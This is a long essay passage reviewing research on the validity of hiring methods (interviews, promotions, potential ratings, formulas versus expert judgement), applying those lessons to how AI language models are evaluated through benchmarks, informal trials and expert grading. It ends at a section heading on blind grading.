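When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a human. Jabarian and Reshidi used data from the same trial to model how an employer should use this choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* explains that an employer hires more people, including more weak ones, if it ignores which interviewer applicants chose. Treating the choice as information about applicants leads to better hires, but leaves weaker applicants worse off than if nobody had a choice. These results depend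 on a model of how applicants behave, so they are less certain than the trial's main comparison.

Adding an AI interview can also change who remains in the applicant pool. In an experiment in *Better Together* (2025), 4,323 applicants for four advertised jobs were invited to an AI interview, but only 1,108 completed it. If three quarters of applicants drop out, an employer may end up with keener employees even if nobody reads the interviews. To rule this out, the researchers included only people who had completed the interview and varied only whether recruiters saw a report on it.

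### Baseball scouts

Baseball teams can measure job performance better than almost any other employer, because officials record what every player does and statisticians can estimate how many wins each one adds. But for most of the twentieth century, teams chose young players largely on the opinions of scouts who watched them play.

*Misidentifying talent*, an essay that compares baseball scouting with hiring programmers, describes reports in which scouts commented on players' faces and builds. Some scouts worried about the weight of Albert Pujols, who became one of the best players of all time. Joe Morgan had outstanding statistics at school, but teams ignored him because he was short. He got his chance when a new team that needed a lot of players hired Bill Wight, a first-time scout. Others mocked Wight for signing "funny looking" players.

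Scouts kept misjudging players even though teams measured performance well, partly because they measured only the players they signed. If Morgan had never turned professional, teams would have had no record of the scouts' mistake. His school statistics were available, but teams took decades to decide to trust such statistics over what they saw. Top teams now employ groups of statisticians.

The essay's examples are famous mistakes, so they can't show how accurate scouts were overall. Scouts also had reason to look beyond a schoolboy's statistics, which he may have earned against weak opponents. But the examples do show that experts can keep relying on an irrelevant trait, such as height, for a long time, even when mistakes are expensive and results are public. Most offices have no statistics to check such impressions against.

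### Promoting the best salespeople

Companies usually promote people for performing well in their current job. Benson, Li and Shue tested how well this works in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), using records of sales staff at 131 American firms. The Peter Principle is the idea that organisations promote people for doing one job well until they reach a job they do badly. Sales is a good field in which to test it because researchers can count both a salesperson's own sales and those of the team they later manage, instead of relying on opinions.

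The best salespeople were more likely to become managers, but they were worse at managing. When a new manager's earlier sales were twice as high, each team member's sales fell by about 7.5%. People who had often shared sales with colleagues tended to be better managers, but firms gave this less weight than individual sales.

Among promoted salespeople, the best sellers can be the worst managers even if the two skills are unrelated in the whole sales force. This happens when a firm promotes anyone whose combined selling and managing skills are high enough, since an excellent seller can then be promoted with little talent for managing, while an average seller needs a lot. The pattern therefore doesn't show that selling well makes someone a bad manager. The same kind of selection affects Google's interview scores, because people hired despite a low score had other strengths.

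In this case, though, the pattern shows that firms accepted less managing ability from their best sellers. A firm that wanted only the best managers would not do that. The firms might still have had a good reason, since the hope of promotion may make everyone sell harder. Benson's team could estimate the cost of the poorer managers but could not tell whether the extra effort was worth it. Selling is also an unusually individual job, and current performance may be a better guide to managing ability where the manager's work is closer to the team's.

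### Ratings of potential

Some companies try to avoid this mistake by rating potential separately from performance. They often use a nine-box grid, on which a supervisor rates each employee low, medium or high on both. A rating of potential is a forecast, like an interviewer's, but the supervisor has known the employee for months or years.

In *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2022), Benson, Li and Shue studied performance and potential ratings for nearly 30,000 management-track employees of a large retail chain. On average, women got higher ratings than men for performance but lower ratings for potential. The lower potential ratings accounted for 30% to 50% of the gender gap in promotions.

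Women later performed better than men with the same potential rating, which is evidence against the idea that the supervisors had seen something the performance ratings missed. Even when women exceeded their supervisors' forecasts, their next potential ratings were still low. The supervisors got feedback, since the employees kept working under them, but it didn't correct the forecasts.

The study's main weakness is that its later performance figures were also supervisors' ratings. If supervisors underrated women's performance as well, the study understates the error in their forecasts. If supervisors gave high performance ratings for reliability in the current job, those ratings may be a poor measure of how someone would lead a department. The data also come from one company, and another retailer may define potential differently.

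### Supervisors who give high ratings

A supervisor who gives higher ratings than another may be more lenient or have a better team. *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* (2020), a study of a Scandinavian service company by Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, found a third possibility: some supervisors apparently gave higher ratings because they got better work out of people. Supervisors at the company gave very different ratings to employees of similar quality. The high raters' teams did better on objective measures, which generosity alone would not explain, and the company also paid these supervisors more.

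One year under a supervisor near the top of the range, instead of one near the bottom, raised an employee's lifetime earnings by 7% to 14% of a year's salary. Hoffman and colleagues cite this research as evidence that managers' discretion can be valuable in skilled work, in contrast to their own results on hiring.

The study covers one company and can't divide each supervisor's ratings exactly into leniency and skill. But it raises a problem for the proposal by Foster and colleagues to correct ratings for supervisors' leniency. At this company, this correction would have lowered some people's ratings for having a good boss, even though their work had improved.

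## Surveys of people who hire, and comparisons of their judgement with a formula

Surveys can show what managers think of interviews in general, which their behaviour in the field doesn't. In the best-known survey of such beliefs, *HR professionals' beliefs about effective human resource practices* (2002), Rynes, Colbert and Brown asked 959 American human resources (HR) professionals to mark statements about research findings as true, false or uncertain. The professionals had far less faith in intelligence and personality tests than the research supported.

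Repeats in the Netherlands, Australia, Finland, South Korea and Spain found similar gaps. The latest repeat, *Selection Myths* (Fisher, Risavy and colleagues, 2020), surveyed 453 people doing HR work in the United States and Canada. According to the research, every statement about hiring in the two surveys was false. The table gives the share of people who thought each one was true.

| Statement | 2002 | 2020 |
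|---|---|---|
| "The most valid employment interviews are designed around an applicant's unique background" | 19% | 58% |
| "Conscientiousness is a better predictor of overall job performance than general mental ability/IQ" | 72% | 55% |
| Screening applicants for values works better than screening for mental ability | 57% | 61% |
| High intelligence is a disadvantage in a low-skilled job | 46% | 31% |
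| Integrity tests fail in practice because so many people lie | 34% | 46% |

The first statement is the closest to a question about structured interviews. In 2002, 70% of respondents correctly called it false, but in 2020 only 25% did. This drop may overstate the loss of knowledge, because the second survey used a commercial online panel, and about a third of its members had no traditional HR job title. Every statement on its list was also false, and people who expect a mixture will mark some of them true. Some of the answers have also become less clear-cut, because Sackett's team lowered the estimated validity of mental ability tests.

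In the 2002 survey, people with a senior certification and those who read academic research agreed with the findings slightly more often. Fisher and colleagues found no such advantage. People who said they regularly ran validity studies even did worse on seven of the ten statements, though they may not have used the term as psychologists do.

Fisher's team also asked how much of the variation in job performance employers can predict at the time of hiring. The average answer was 59.6%, which would require a correlation of .77. The combinations of five methods that Sackett's team tried have an average correlation of .47, which explains 22% of the variation. However, few people think in shares of variance. A respondent who meant that employers make the right choice about 60% of the time would be close to the truth, because a validity of .31 is enough to pick the better of two candidates that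 often.

### The belief that experience lets one read people

Many practitioners know the research but don't apply it to themselves. Highhouse's *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection* describes a survey of 206 HR professionals. They agreed by more than three to one that tests are an effective way to evaluate candidates. By the same margin, they agreed that an informal discussion reveals more, and that one can "read between the lines" to tell whether someone is suitable.

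Highhouse traces this to the beliefs that near-perfect prediction is possible and that experience makes people good at intuitive prediction. If the first belief were true, a better judge could have avoided every bad hire. *Why don't they learn?*, a reply to Highhouse, adds that managers probably assume they were right about everyone they rejected, which gives them a long list of apparent successes.

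An experiment with retail managers suggests that an interview inspires trust regardless of which trait it measures. The managers gave more weight to extraversion than to mental ability when extraversion came from an unstructured interview and ability from a written test. When the researchers swapped the two methods, the managers gave more weight to ability.

Evidence that experience creates this trust is weaker. In what appears to be the same survey of 206 professionals, those with more years in HR were slightly less inclined to hire by intuition (r = −.20). A general preference for intuitive decisions correlated much more strongly with this inclination (r = .64), though the questionnaires measuring the two overlapped.

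To address whether some people really can read candidates, Highhouse cites a 1996 study in which chance could explain all the differences in validity between interviewers. But the study used structured interviews, which leave less room for personal skill.

### Impression against formula

Even a good interviewer has to combine the interview with everything else known about a candidate. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, made this step a subject of research in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared experts, who judged by overall impression, with formulas, which apply the same fixed rules to everyone's information. About 20 studies had made this comparison by then, and in all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts.

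In one of these studies, from 1943, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted students' grades. Predictions from a formula using school rank and a test correlated .45 with the grades, and the counsellors' predictions correlated .35. Highhouse reports only this result, but the study had a second group of students, for whom the correlations were .70 for the formula and .69 for the counsellors.

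*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from workplaces and universities to compare experts' judgement with a formula. The experts always had at least roughly the same information as the formula, and often more.

| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, used on new people | Impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
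| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Advancement | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| University grades | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic results | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

The table has two columns for the formula because researchers often choose the weights that best fit the people they are studying, and those weights work less well on other groups. The stricter column adjusts for this. For job performance, the formula's advantage over impressions is 57% before the adjustment and 43% after it. For advancement, the formula has no advantage after the adjustment.

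Five of the nine job-performance samples avoid this problem because their formulas gave every score equal weight. Weighted by sample size, those five average .32 for the formula and .22 for the experts. This smaller gap is probably the fairest estimate, although it rests on fewer than a thousand people. The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was 38 graduate students, whose results correlated .74 with faculty ratings and .54 with the formula.

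These findings don't show that employers should replace interviews with tests, because several of the formulas included interview ratings. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information about candidates but worse at combining it. Most of the experts in the job-performance samples were trained assessors, so the results may not apply exactly to a manager who has only a CV and an hour of conversation to go on.

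### How shifting weights lower validity

Suppose three candidates each have scores out of ten for a work sample, a test and an interview. The formula takes the plain average. The expert thinks the three scores matter equally in general, but for each candidate finds one score especially telling and counts it three times.

| Candidate | Work sample | Test | Interview | Formula | Expert counts three times | Expert's score |
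|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6.0 | Work sample | 6.8 |
| Omar | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6.0 | Interview | 5.2 |
| Petra | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | Test | 6.2 |

Nadia and Omar have identical scores, yet the expert ranks one first and the other last. The expert could give a sensible reason for each choice, perhaps that Nadia's work is strong enough on its own or that Omar will have to deal with clients. But the difference in their rankings is noise unless those reasons are right more often than chance.

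To see the effect on validity, suppose each score correlates .30 with later performance and the three are unrelated to each other. If the expert's choice of the telling score is no better than random, the validity of the combined score is

.30 × (sum of the weights) / √(sum of the squared weights)

This is .30 × 3/√3, or .52, for the formula and .30 × 5/√11, or .45, for the expert. Averaged over many candidates, the expert's weights are equal, like the formula's, so the loss comes entirely from inconsistency.

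Real scores are usually correlated, so the weights matter less. If the three scores correlate .30 with each other, the formula has a validity of .41 and the expert .38, a loss of about 6%. In the five equal-weight samples, experts lost nearly a third. Even an expert who used only one score for each candidate, chosen at random, would lose 27%. Shifting weights therefore probably explain only part of the gap. Irrelevant impressions may explain some of the rest, because they dilute the useful scores.

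A formula can even predict better than the expert it imitates. Researchers work out how much weight the expert has given each piece of information on average, then apply those weights consistently. When Robyn Dawes did this in 1971 for a committee choosing graduate students, the committee's own ratings correlated .19 with later success, and the formula's correlated .25. The part of the committee's ratings that the formula left out correlated .01 with later success. The .19 came from only 23 students, so this study proves little by itself, but a 2008 meta-analysis of similar research also found that experts' departures from their usual weights added almost nothing to accuracy.

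### Why people resist the formula

Neumann, Niessen and Meijer (2021), in *Implementing evidence-based assessment and selection in organizations*, reviewed 21 papers on what makes people use or reject evidence-based hiring methods. One reason for resistance is the loss of autonomy. When 296 working adults imagined hiring someone for their old job, they felt 1.8 standard deviations less free with a structured interview than with an unstructured one. Using a formula to combine the results reduced their sense of freedom by only 0.3 standard deviations. Managers who dislike formulas may therefore dislike scripted questions even more.

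People are much more willing to use a formula if they have a little control over it. In a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 32% of students chose to use a formula they couldn't change, but about three quarters did if they could adjust its predictions slightly. Those who could adjust it also made more accurate predictions, because the others more often relied on their own judgement. In another experiment, people were more willing to use a formula for hiring when they could set its weights themselves.

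Status is another reason. In a 2016 study by Nolan and colleagues, 468 working adults gave an HR manager less credit for hiring decisions made with a structured interview or a computer's calculation. People with hiring experience expected others to see them this way, and those who felt their status was under threat were less willing to use these methods. Highhouse cites similar research in which people rated doctors who used a computer to diagnose ankle injuries as less competent than those who used no aid.

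A manager can therefore have a sensible personal reason to avoid a method that would help the company. Teaching managers about the research won't remove that reason, but giving them credit for designing a good procedure might.

People also forgive their own mistakes more easily than a formula's. Students in a 2015 experiment were less likely to use a formula after seeing it make errors, even when it had done better than they had. Seeing their own errors did not make them trust their own judgement less. So feedback, the usual remedy for overconfidence, may make people reject the better method.

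Most of this evidence comes from online experiments with students or paid volunteers, who did not have to impress colleagues or deal with the consequences of a bad hire. The findings on status are somewhat more convincing because a survey of 127 Belgian HR professionals found a similar pattern for related motives. Those who wanted personal contact with candidates tended to use less structure in their interviews (r = −.28), as did those who wanted to keep their autonomy (r = −.19).

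Kuncel and colleagues suggest compromises, such as using the formula to choose the finalists, or starting from its score and allowing small adjustments, each with a written reason. An employer could later use these reasons to check whether the adjustments helped.

### The best case for the interview

So far, the test has been how well a method predicts performance. Defenders of the unstructured interview can reply that it has other purposes.

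One purpose of an interview is to persuade good candidates to join, since an employer who picks the right person gains nothing if that person goes elsewhere. Judge and colleagues treat applicants' reactions to the interview as a research subject of its own. But a human interviewer isn't always necessary for persuading candidates. In the Philippine trial, AI interviews raised the number of people who started work by more than they raised the number of offers, so they can't have made applicants less willing to accept. Those were entry-level jobs, and a senior candidate with several offers may care much more about meeting a future boss.

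Selling the job can also interfere with judging the candidate. In a Canadian survey of 131 experienced interviewers, those who focused more on selecting candidates than on attracting them asked more consistent questions and took more notes. An employer can avoid the conflict by holding a structured interview first and an unstructured conversation after deciding to make an offer.

Interviews are also used to check fit, meaning whether the person and the organisation suit each other. According to Neumann and colleagues, professional magazines often treat "cultural fit" as equal in importance to performance, but base their advice largely on personal experience. In the study of 15 firms, the managers who overruled the job test most often had hires who left sooner, which suggests that managers are not good at judging fit. Candidates may still learn something useful about the job and the boss from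 an interview. Validity studies don't measure this benefit, and there seems to be little evidence on whether an interview provides it better than a day of trial work would.

An interview might also reveal a rare but decisive fact. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that the person has just broken a leg should ignore it. Highhouse replies that such "broken-leg" facts add almost nothing to accuracy on average, and that people think they have found one far too often because these facts make good stories.

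An average correlation is a poor test of this claim, though. Suppose one candidate in a thousand has a hidden problem that would put their performance four standard deviations below average. An interview that always detected it would raise validity only from .45 to about .47, but it might prevent a disastrous hire.

False alarms are the more serious objection. If 5 candidates in 1,000 have a disqualifying problem, and an interviewer spots 4 of them but wrongly suspects one in twenty of the others, about 50 good candidates lose the job. Nobody seems to know how often real interviews uncover such problems or raise false alarms. When an employer knows what to look for, such as a missing licence, a routine check is safer than relying on the interview to reveal it.

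The most ambitious defence of interviews concerns exceptional people. In *Talent* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Daniel Gross argue that the discouraging research mostly covers ordinary jobs and interviewers with no special skill. To find creative people, they recommend conversation that gets candidates away from prepared answers, for example by asking which browser tabs they have open.

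Cowen and Gross are right about the gap in the research. Most studies compare interviews with supervisors' ratings in common jobs, which are little help in predicting who will start an important company. But this gap doesn't show that free conversation works better for exceptional people. Cowen and Gross rely largely on their own experience of choosing people, and experienced baseball scouts still misjudged players.

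Exceptional people are also hard to find because they are rare. If performance and interview scores follow the normal distribution, about 3% of candidates with interview scores in the top 1% will also be in the top 1% of performers when validity is .19, and about 9% when it is .42. Both are better than the 1% expected by chance, and an investor who needs one great success among many failures could profit from the improvement. But even at .42, an interviewer who feels sure they have found such a person will be wrong about nine times in ten.

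For rare and complex jobs, Kuncel and colleagues propose a test in which experts write down specific predictions about each candidate and check them later. Investors and grant-makers are well placed to do this because the later achievements of applicants they reject are often public.

Some people in such a field are much less confident than Cowen and Gross. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, published *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* in 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Chan writes that it is hard to tell whether someone will do well in a job, and harder still whether they could become a great researcher. This applies to job interviews and first impressions at conferences, but especially to people's judgements of themselves. Chan also writes that someone who does badly in one role may do well in another that looks similar.

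Chan believes interviewers disagree so much that a candidate one rejects may well impress the next, but offers this as an opinion, not a measurement. Chan advises new researchers to take rejections less seriously and try more things.

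## The argument that AI is judged by similar methods

Companies choosing an AI to do some of their work face much the same problem as employers choosing whom to hire. The AI is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write answers, reports and code. Buyers compare models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, or they use a model for a while and form an impression. If interviews and performance reviews are poor measures of people's talent, these ways of judging AI may be poor too.

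### Three comparisons with hiring

Hiring is an unsolved problem, but on one view employers can still judge applicants far better than anyone can judge whether a language model can do a job, because employers know which skills tend to go together in people. An applicant who knows the accounting standards and can balance a set of books can probably learn the rest of an accountant's work. Nobody has comparable experience with models, so a model that passes an accounting exam may be unable to track down a missing invoice. On this view, experts need to examine models job by job and look at how they reach their answers.

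Reading a model's reasoning may be less useful for judging it than it seems. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read models' step-by-step reasoning and answered multiple-choice questions about which steps depended on which others. On average they got 29% right, and nobody got more than half right. Like the students who thought they learned "valuable information" from random answers, readers can see connections in a model's reasoning that aren't there.

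In *Giving your AI a Job Interview* (2025), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick applies the comparison to choosing an AI model. He accepts that benchmarks taken together seem to track some underlying ability, although many of their answers are public and it is often unclear what a question measures. One popular benchmark, for example, asks for the cranial capacity of *Homo erectus*. He thinks individuals can choose a model by feel, but an organisation that will rely on one for thousands of decisions should interview it rigorously, by giving it realistic tasks from the organisation's own work several times and having experts assess the results.

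For example, Mollick gave several models a short pitch for a company that delivers guacamole by drone, and asked each model ten times to rate the idea from 1 to 10. Each model's ratings were quite consistent, but the models differed by as much as 3 or 4 points. Mollick would have given the idea a 2 at most.

Supervisors also agree more with themselves than with each other. Repeating the question makes it unlikely that luck explains the gap between the models' ratings, but ten ratings of one idea are evidence about only that idea. A model that rates it 8 may give high ratings to all business plans or only to this kind, and a company could find out which by asking about many plans. To find out which model's ratings were right, the company would need plans whose outcomes it already knew but which were too recent to be in the models' training data.

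What Mollick calls an interview is closer to a graded work sample, so the poor record of unstructured interviews doesn't count against it.

Benn Stancil, who writes about data and software, thinks AI benchmarks are repeating the history of interview puzzles. Stancil writes in *WAC* (2026) that companies once gave applicants logic puzzles because they had little time with them and could think of nothing better. Google later called its brainteasers a waste of time, and some companies began giving applicants trial work instead. Linear, a software company, pays finalists to work with its team on a real project for two to five days, using its internal tools. Many AI products are now agents, which carry out a series of steps with other software. Stancil argues that their usefulness depends on an office's own files, tools and habits, which no standard test can include.

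Stancil therefore suggests asking how much better a product is than a general-purpose agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, connected to a company's own data. The title is short for "wins above Claude and Co.", after a baseball statistic that compares players with an easily available replacement. This standard is sensible and close to the one Kornhauser and Kingsbury proposed for employment tests in 1924. The history behind it is less well supported. Google published few details of its data, and Stancil gives no figures showing that Linear's trials predict later work better than its interviews did. Future colleagues also judge the candidate at the end of a trial of a few days, and they may like someone for the same irrelevant reasons as an interviewer.

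### The argument in steps

None of these comparisons is a complete argument for distrusting claims about AI. Written out, that argument would run as follows:

1. Interviews, ratings and similar methods measure people's abilities weakly.
2. People trust these methods more than their accuracy justifies.
3. People judge AI by the same kind of method.
4. Confident claims about AI's abilities therefore deserve a discount.

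Sackett's estimates of .19 for unstructured interviews and .42 for structured ones support the first premise, although .42 is weak only compared with what people expect. Experiments and surveys support the second premise, but they concern judgements of people. Someone who trusts interviews too much could still trust benchmarks too little, so the argument also needs evidence that people overrate what they learn from testing AI.

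Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They used about 19,000 of these judgements to model how people generalise from a model's answers, and so to predict which questions people would give to various AI models. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose for them, because a few good answers made people too confident.

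A better model can do worse in practice. Suppose it can handle arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who has seen it solve an advanced problem will give it basic ones too, and get wrong answers. The user would never give basic calculus to a weaker model that can only do arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues studied models that are now old. They also showed people only one answer at a time, so a longer trial might teach users more. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

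### Which method matches which

The third premise is easier to test one method at a time.

| Judging people | Judging AI | Main similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured interview | Informal trial | The judge picks the questions and keeps no score | The user can start again and repeat a question exactly |
| Standardised test | Benchmark | Every candidate gets the same tasks and scoring | The model may have seen the answers in training |
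| Performance review | Expert grading | The score is someone's opinion of the work | Graders need not know who did the work |
| Work trial | Deployment | The tasks and tools are real | A company can try many models on the same work |

Of the ways people judge AI, the informal trial is most like a job interview. A user asks a model a few favourite questions, without fixed tasks or a scoring rule, and usually doesn't check the impression later. Like an interviewer, the user will probably make sense of whatever answers come back and lack the feedback to correct a wrong impression.

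Expert grading can be better than an ordinary performance review. Mollick's example of a good AI interview is GDPval, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI. Experts graded the work without knowing whether a person or an AI had done it, and spent over an hour on each question. A supervisor knows whose work it is, may have hired that person, and can seldom compare the work with another employee's attempt at the same task.

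Benchmarks have the least in common with interviews. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81% scored at least some answers by matching them exactly to a correct one. Only 13% used human ratings. The unreliability of interviews is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a benchmark score. It would be fairer to compare benchmarks with tests of mental ability or samples of work.

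### What is easier with a model

An applicant given the same interview twice would remember the questions, but a model can start afresh each time. If a model completes a task in 70% of attempts, evaluators can't distinguish it from one that succeeds half the time after seeing a single attempt, but an estimate from a thousand attempts will typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of its true success rate. Evaluators often neglect this advantage. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Repeating a test also can't make up for a poor choice of tasks.

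A company can also give the models it rejected the same work as the one it chose. Employers can rarely make this comparison with job applicants, but with models it requires little more than computing time and the effort of grading.

Researchers can change an AI model or its test and observe the effect in ways that psychologists can't with job applicants. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that researchers can reorder the answers for the same model, or give several models identical extra training so that all are equally prepared for a test.

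Finally, software can check some kinds of output exactly, for instance by running a program the model has written. This avoids the criterion problem with supervisors' ratings, but the check itself may be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in a popular coding benchmark, chosen because one of the company's models did not solve them consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, including many tests that rejected working code, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was seriously flawed.

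### Questions the model has seen before

The same audit found an error in the opposite direction. Every model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which means it had seen them in training. Models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it.

This worry predates language models. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) notes that developers can study the tasks in a human intelligence test, work out a general solution and write it into a program, so the score reflects the developers' intelligence. Today test material often gets into models by accident, because they learn from public text. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed used some tasks from human exams or other existing sources. An organisation can avoid most of this problem by testing models on its own unpublished work, as Mollick recommends.

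### Whether a model's skills go together

A short exam can show that a person understands something because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few questions will reveal it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that such an exam is valid for models only if they misunderstand things in the same ways as people. Otherwise a model could pass an exam that would show understanding in a person and still fail at related tasks.

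To test this, they asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met certain conditions, and misclassified about 27% of examples, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These results show that a correct definition was a poor guide to what those models could do. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the error rates are out of date. The comparison is also too generous to people, since many students can recite definitions they can't apply.

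Across models, though, skills are correlated. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how dozens of benchmarks ranked 53 models. Rankings from reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed with each other about as closely as rankings from benchmarks of the same kind. A model that beats its rivals on reasoning will probably beat them on knowledge too, even if it fails at some tasks that people find easy.

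Benchmarks that used an AI to grade free-form answers tended to rank models alike, whether they tested reasoning, comprehension or refusing harmful requests. Sharing this scoring method predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than testing the same thing did. The halo effect causes a similar problem in performance reviews.

Models' scores may also correlate for a different reason than people's do. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor behind scores on a public leaderboard seemed to be little more than model size. Size can still be a useful guide, because larger models tend to do better at many tasks, but it won't help a company choose between leading models of similar size.

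Suppose a benchmark correlates .80 with usefulness at work across all models, and the scores of the leading models spread only a fifth as widely as the scores of all models. Among the leaders, the correlation would be .26. Because of range restriction, again, a benchmark that tracks the progress of AI well can be a poor way to choose this year's best model for a particular office.

### Human tests given to models

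In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people. Rephrasing the questions made little difference to most models' answers, but reversing the order of the answer options, which hardly affects people, changed many answers. One model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test after the reversal.

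The scores on different tests were related much as they are in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism. But the scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users. For sexism and racism, the correlation was negative, so models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Jung and colleagues used only one realistic task for each trait, and another task might have given a different result.

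A more favourable study, *AI Psychometrics* (2026), gave four older models a questionnaire about accepting new technology and found that their answers generally met the usual standards of validity. In Jung's study, the answers were consistent with one another but did not match behaviour, so the two results are compatible if *AI Psychometrics* mostly shows that kind of consistency.

Sühr and colleagues explain why a human test may fail to carry over. Psychologists often describe the answer to a test question as

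answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

where the loading is how strongly the question reflects the trait. They estimate the baseline and loading from a sample of people. If the loading is different for models, the same score means something different, as it would if someone put a heart monitor on a robot arm and read off its pulse. Researchers therefore have to show that the loadings match before they compare a model's score with a person's.

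This is a strong objection to saying that a model has a certain IQ or personality, but it matters less to a company that wants a model to process its invoices. If the company tests the model on similar invoices, it doesn't need to know which trait the test measures.

### Prompts, tools and people

An employer interviews the same person who will do the job, but a tested AI model may be only one part of what a company uses. Even small differences in how researchers ask the questions can change the results. When Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with an earlier team's, the average correlation was .74 on ten benchmarks but only .25 on four others, probably because the two teams had prompted the models differently. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, so both figures are rough.

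*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes the longer chain that leads from a test to a decision. A model gets a high score, a company builds a product from it with search and other tools, a professional reviews the output, and a manager expects savings. One study may correctly show that the model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and another that a law firm's lawyers produce good memos with an AI product. The two studies don't combine into one argument unless someone shows that the score predicts how the product performs. The second study may even make the first unnecessary, because it tests how the firm actually works.

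For the same reason, nobody can apply the .19 or .42 from interview research to AI. Those figures describe how well particular methods predict people's later ratings. To know how much to discount an AI test, researchers have to compare its results with the AI's later work.

### Discounting denials as well

The argument applies to unfavourable claims as well as favourable ones. The prediction rule, r × score, moves a bad result towards the average as much as a good one. If a test has a validity of .40, a model that scores two standard deviations below average on it will probably be only 0.8 standard deviations below average at the work.

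Faulty tests also produce errors in both directions. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken in a second coding benchmark, which it had recommended as a replacement for the first. Some tests reject correct code, and others accept incomplete work. Claims that AI can't do something also go out of date. The leading models' pass rate on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The broken tasks make both figures uncertain, but anyone who had said at the start that AI couldn't do such work would soon have had to reconsider.

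Informal trials can also make people too pessimistic. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people used an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at what people find easy seems less predictable. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference to use overall, but there were signs of a difference among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI. Giving up on a tool that makes many mistakes can be reasonable, but not when the mistakes are on tasks that reveal little about the work the person needs done.

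Small samples mislead both enthusiasts and sceptics. A model that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten successes don't show that it is reliable. Ten failures don't show that a model can't do the task either, because one that succeeds 20% of the time has the same chance of failing all ten.

When the question is whether AI can do something at all, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model writes a correct proof of a new theorem, that is enough to establish that it can do so at least once. If it fails, a different model, prompt or set of tools might still have worked, and anyone concluding that AI can't prove the theorem would have to rule those out.

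## Studies of whether AI evaluations predict real work

To measure the predictive validity of an AI benchmark, researchers would score many models on it, give all of them the same real work and correlate the two sets of results. Psychologists have well over a hundred such correlations for job interviews. No published study seems to do all of this for AI with enough models to give a trustworthy figure, but several studies do part of it, and some come fairly close.

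### A hiring test given to a model

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that the model had outscored every previous human candidate on its take-home test for performance engineers, who make software run faster. The model kept to the candidates' two-hour limit, but Anthropic combined several parallel attempts and selected among them, while a candidate submits only one. Without a time limit, the model equalled the best human score.

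Anthropic pointed out that the test leaves out collaboration, communication and the instincts that engineers develop over years. People who score this well have usually picked up some of those skills, but a model may not have, so the test's validity for people doesn't carry over to models.

The result is still good evidence that the model could do this kind of work. The score depends on how fast the finished code runs, which is part of the job and leaves little room for subjective judgment. Anthropic engineer Tristan Hume explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) that the company had to redesign the test because it could no longer tell its best candidates' work from the model's.

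### Blind grading by professionals

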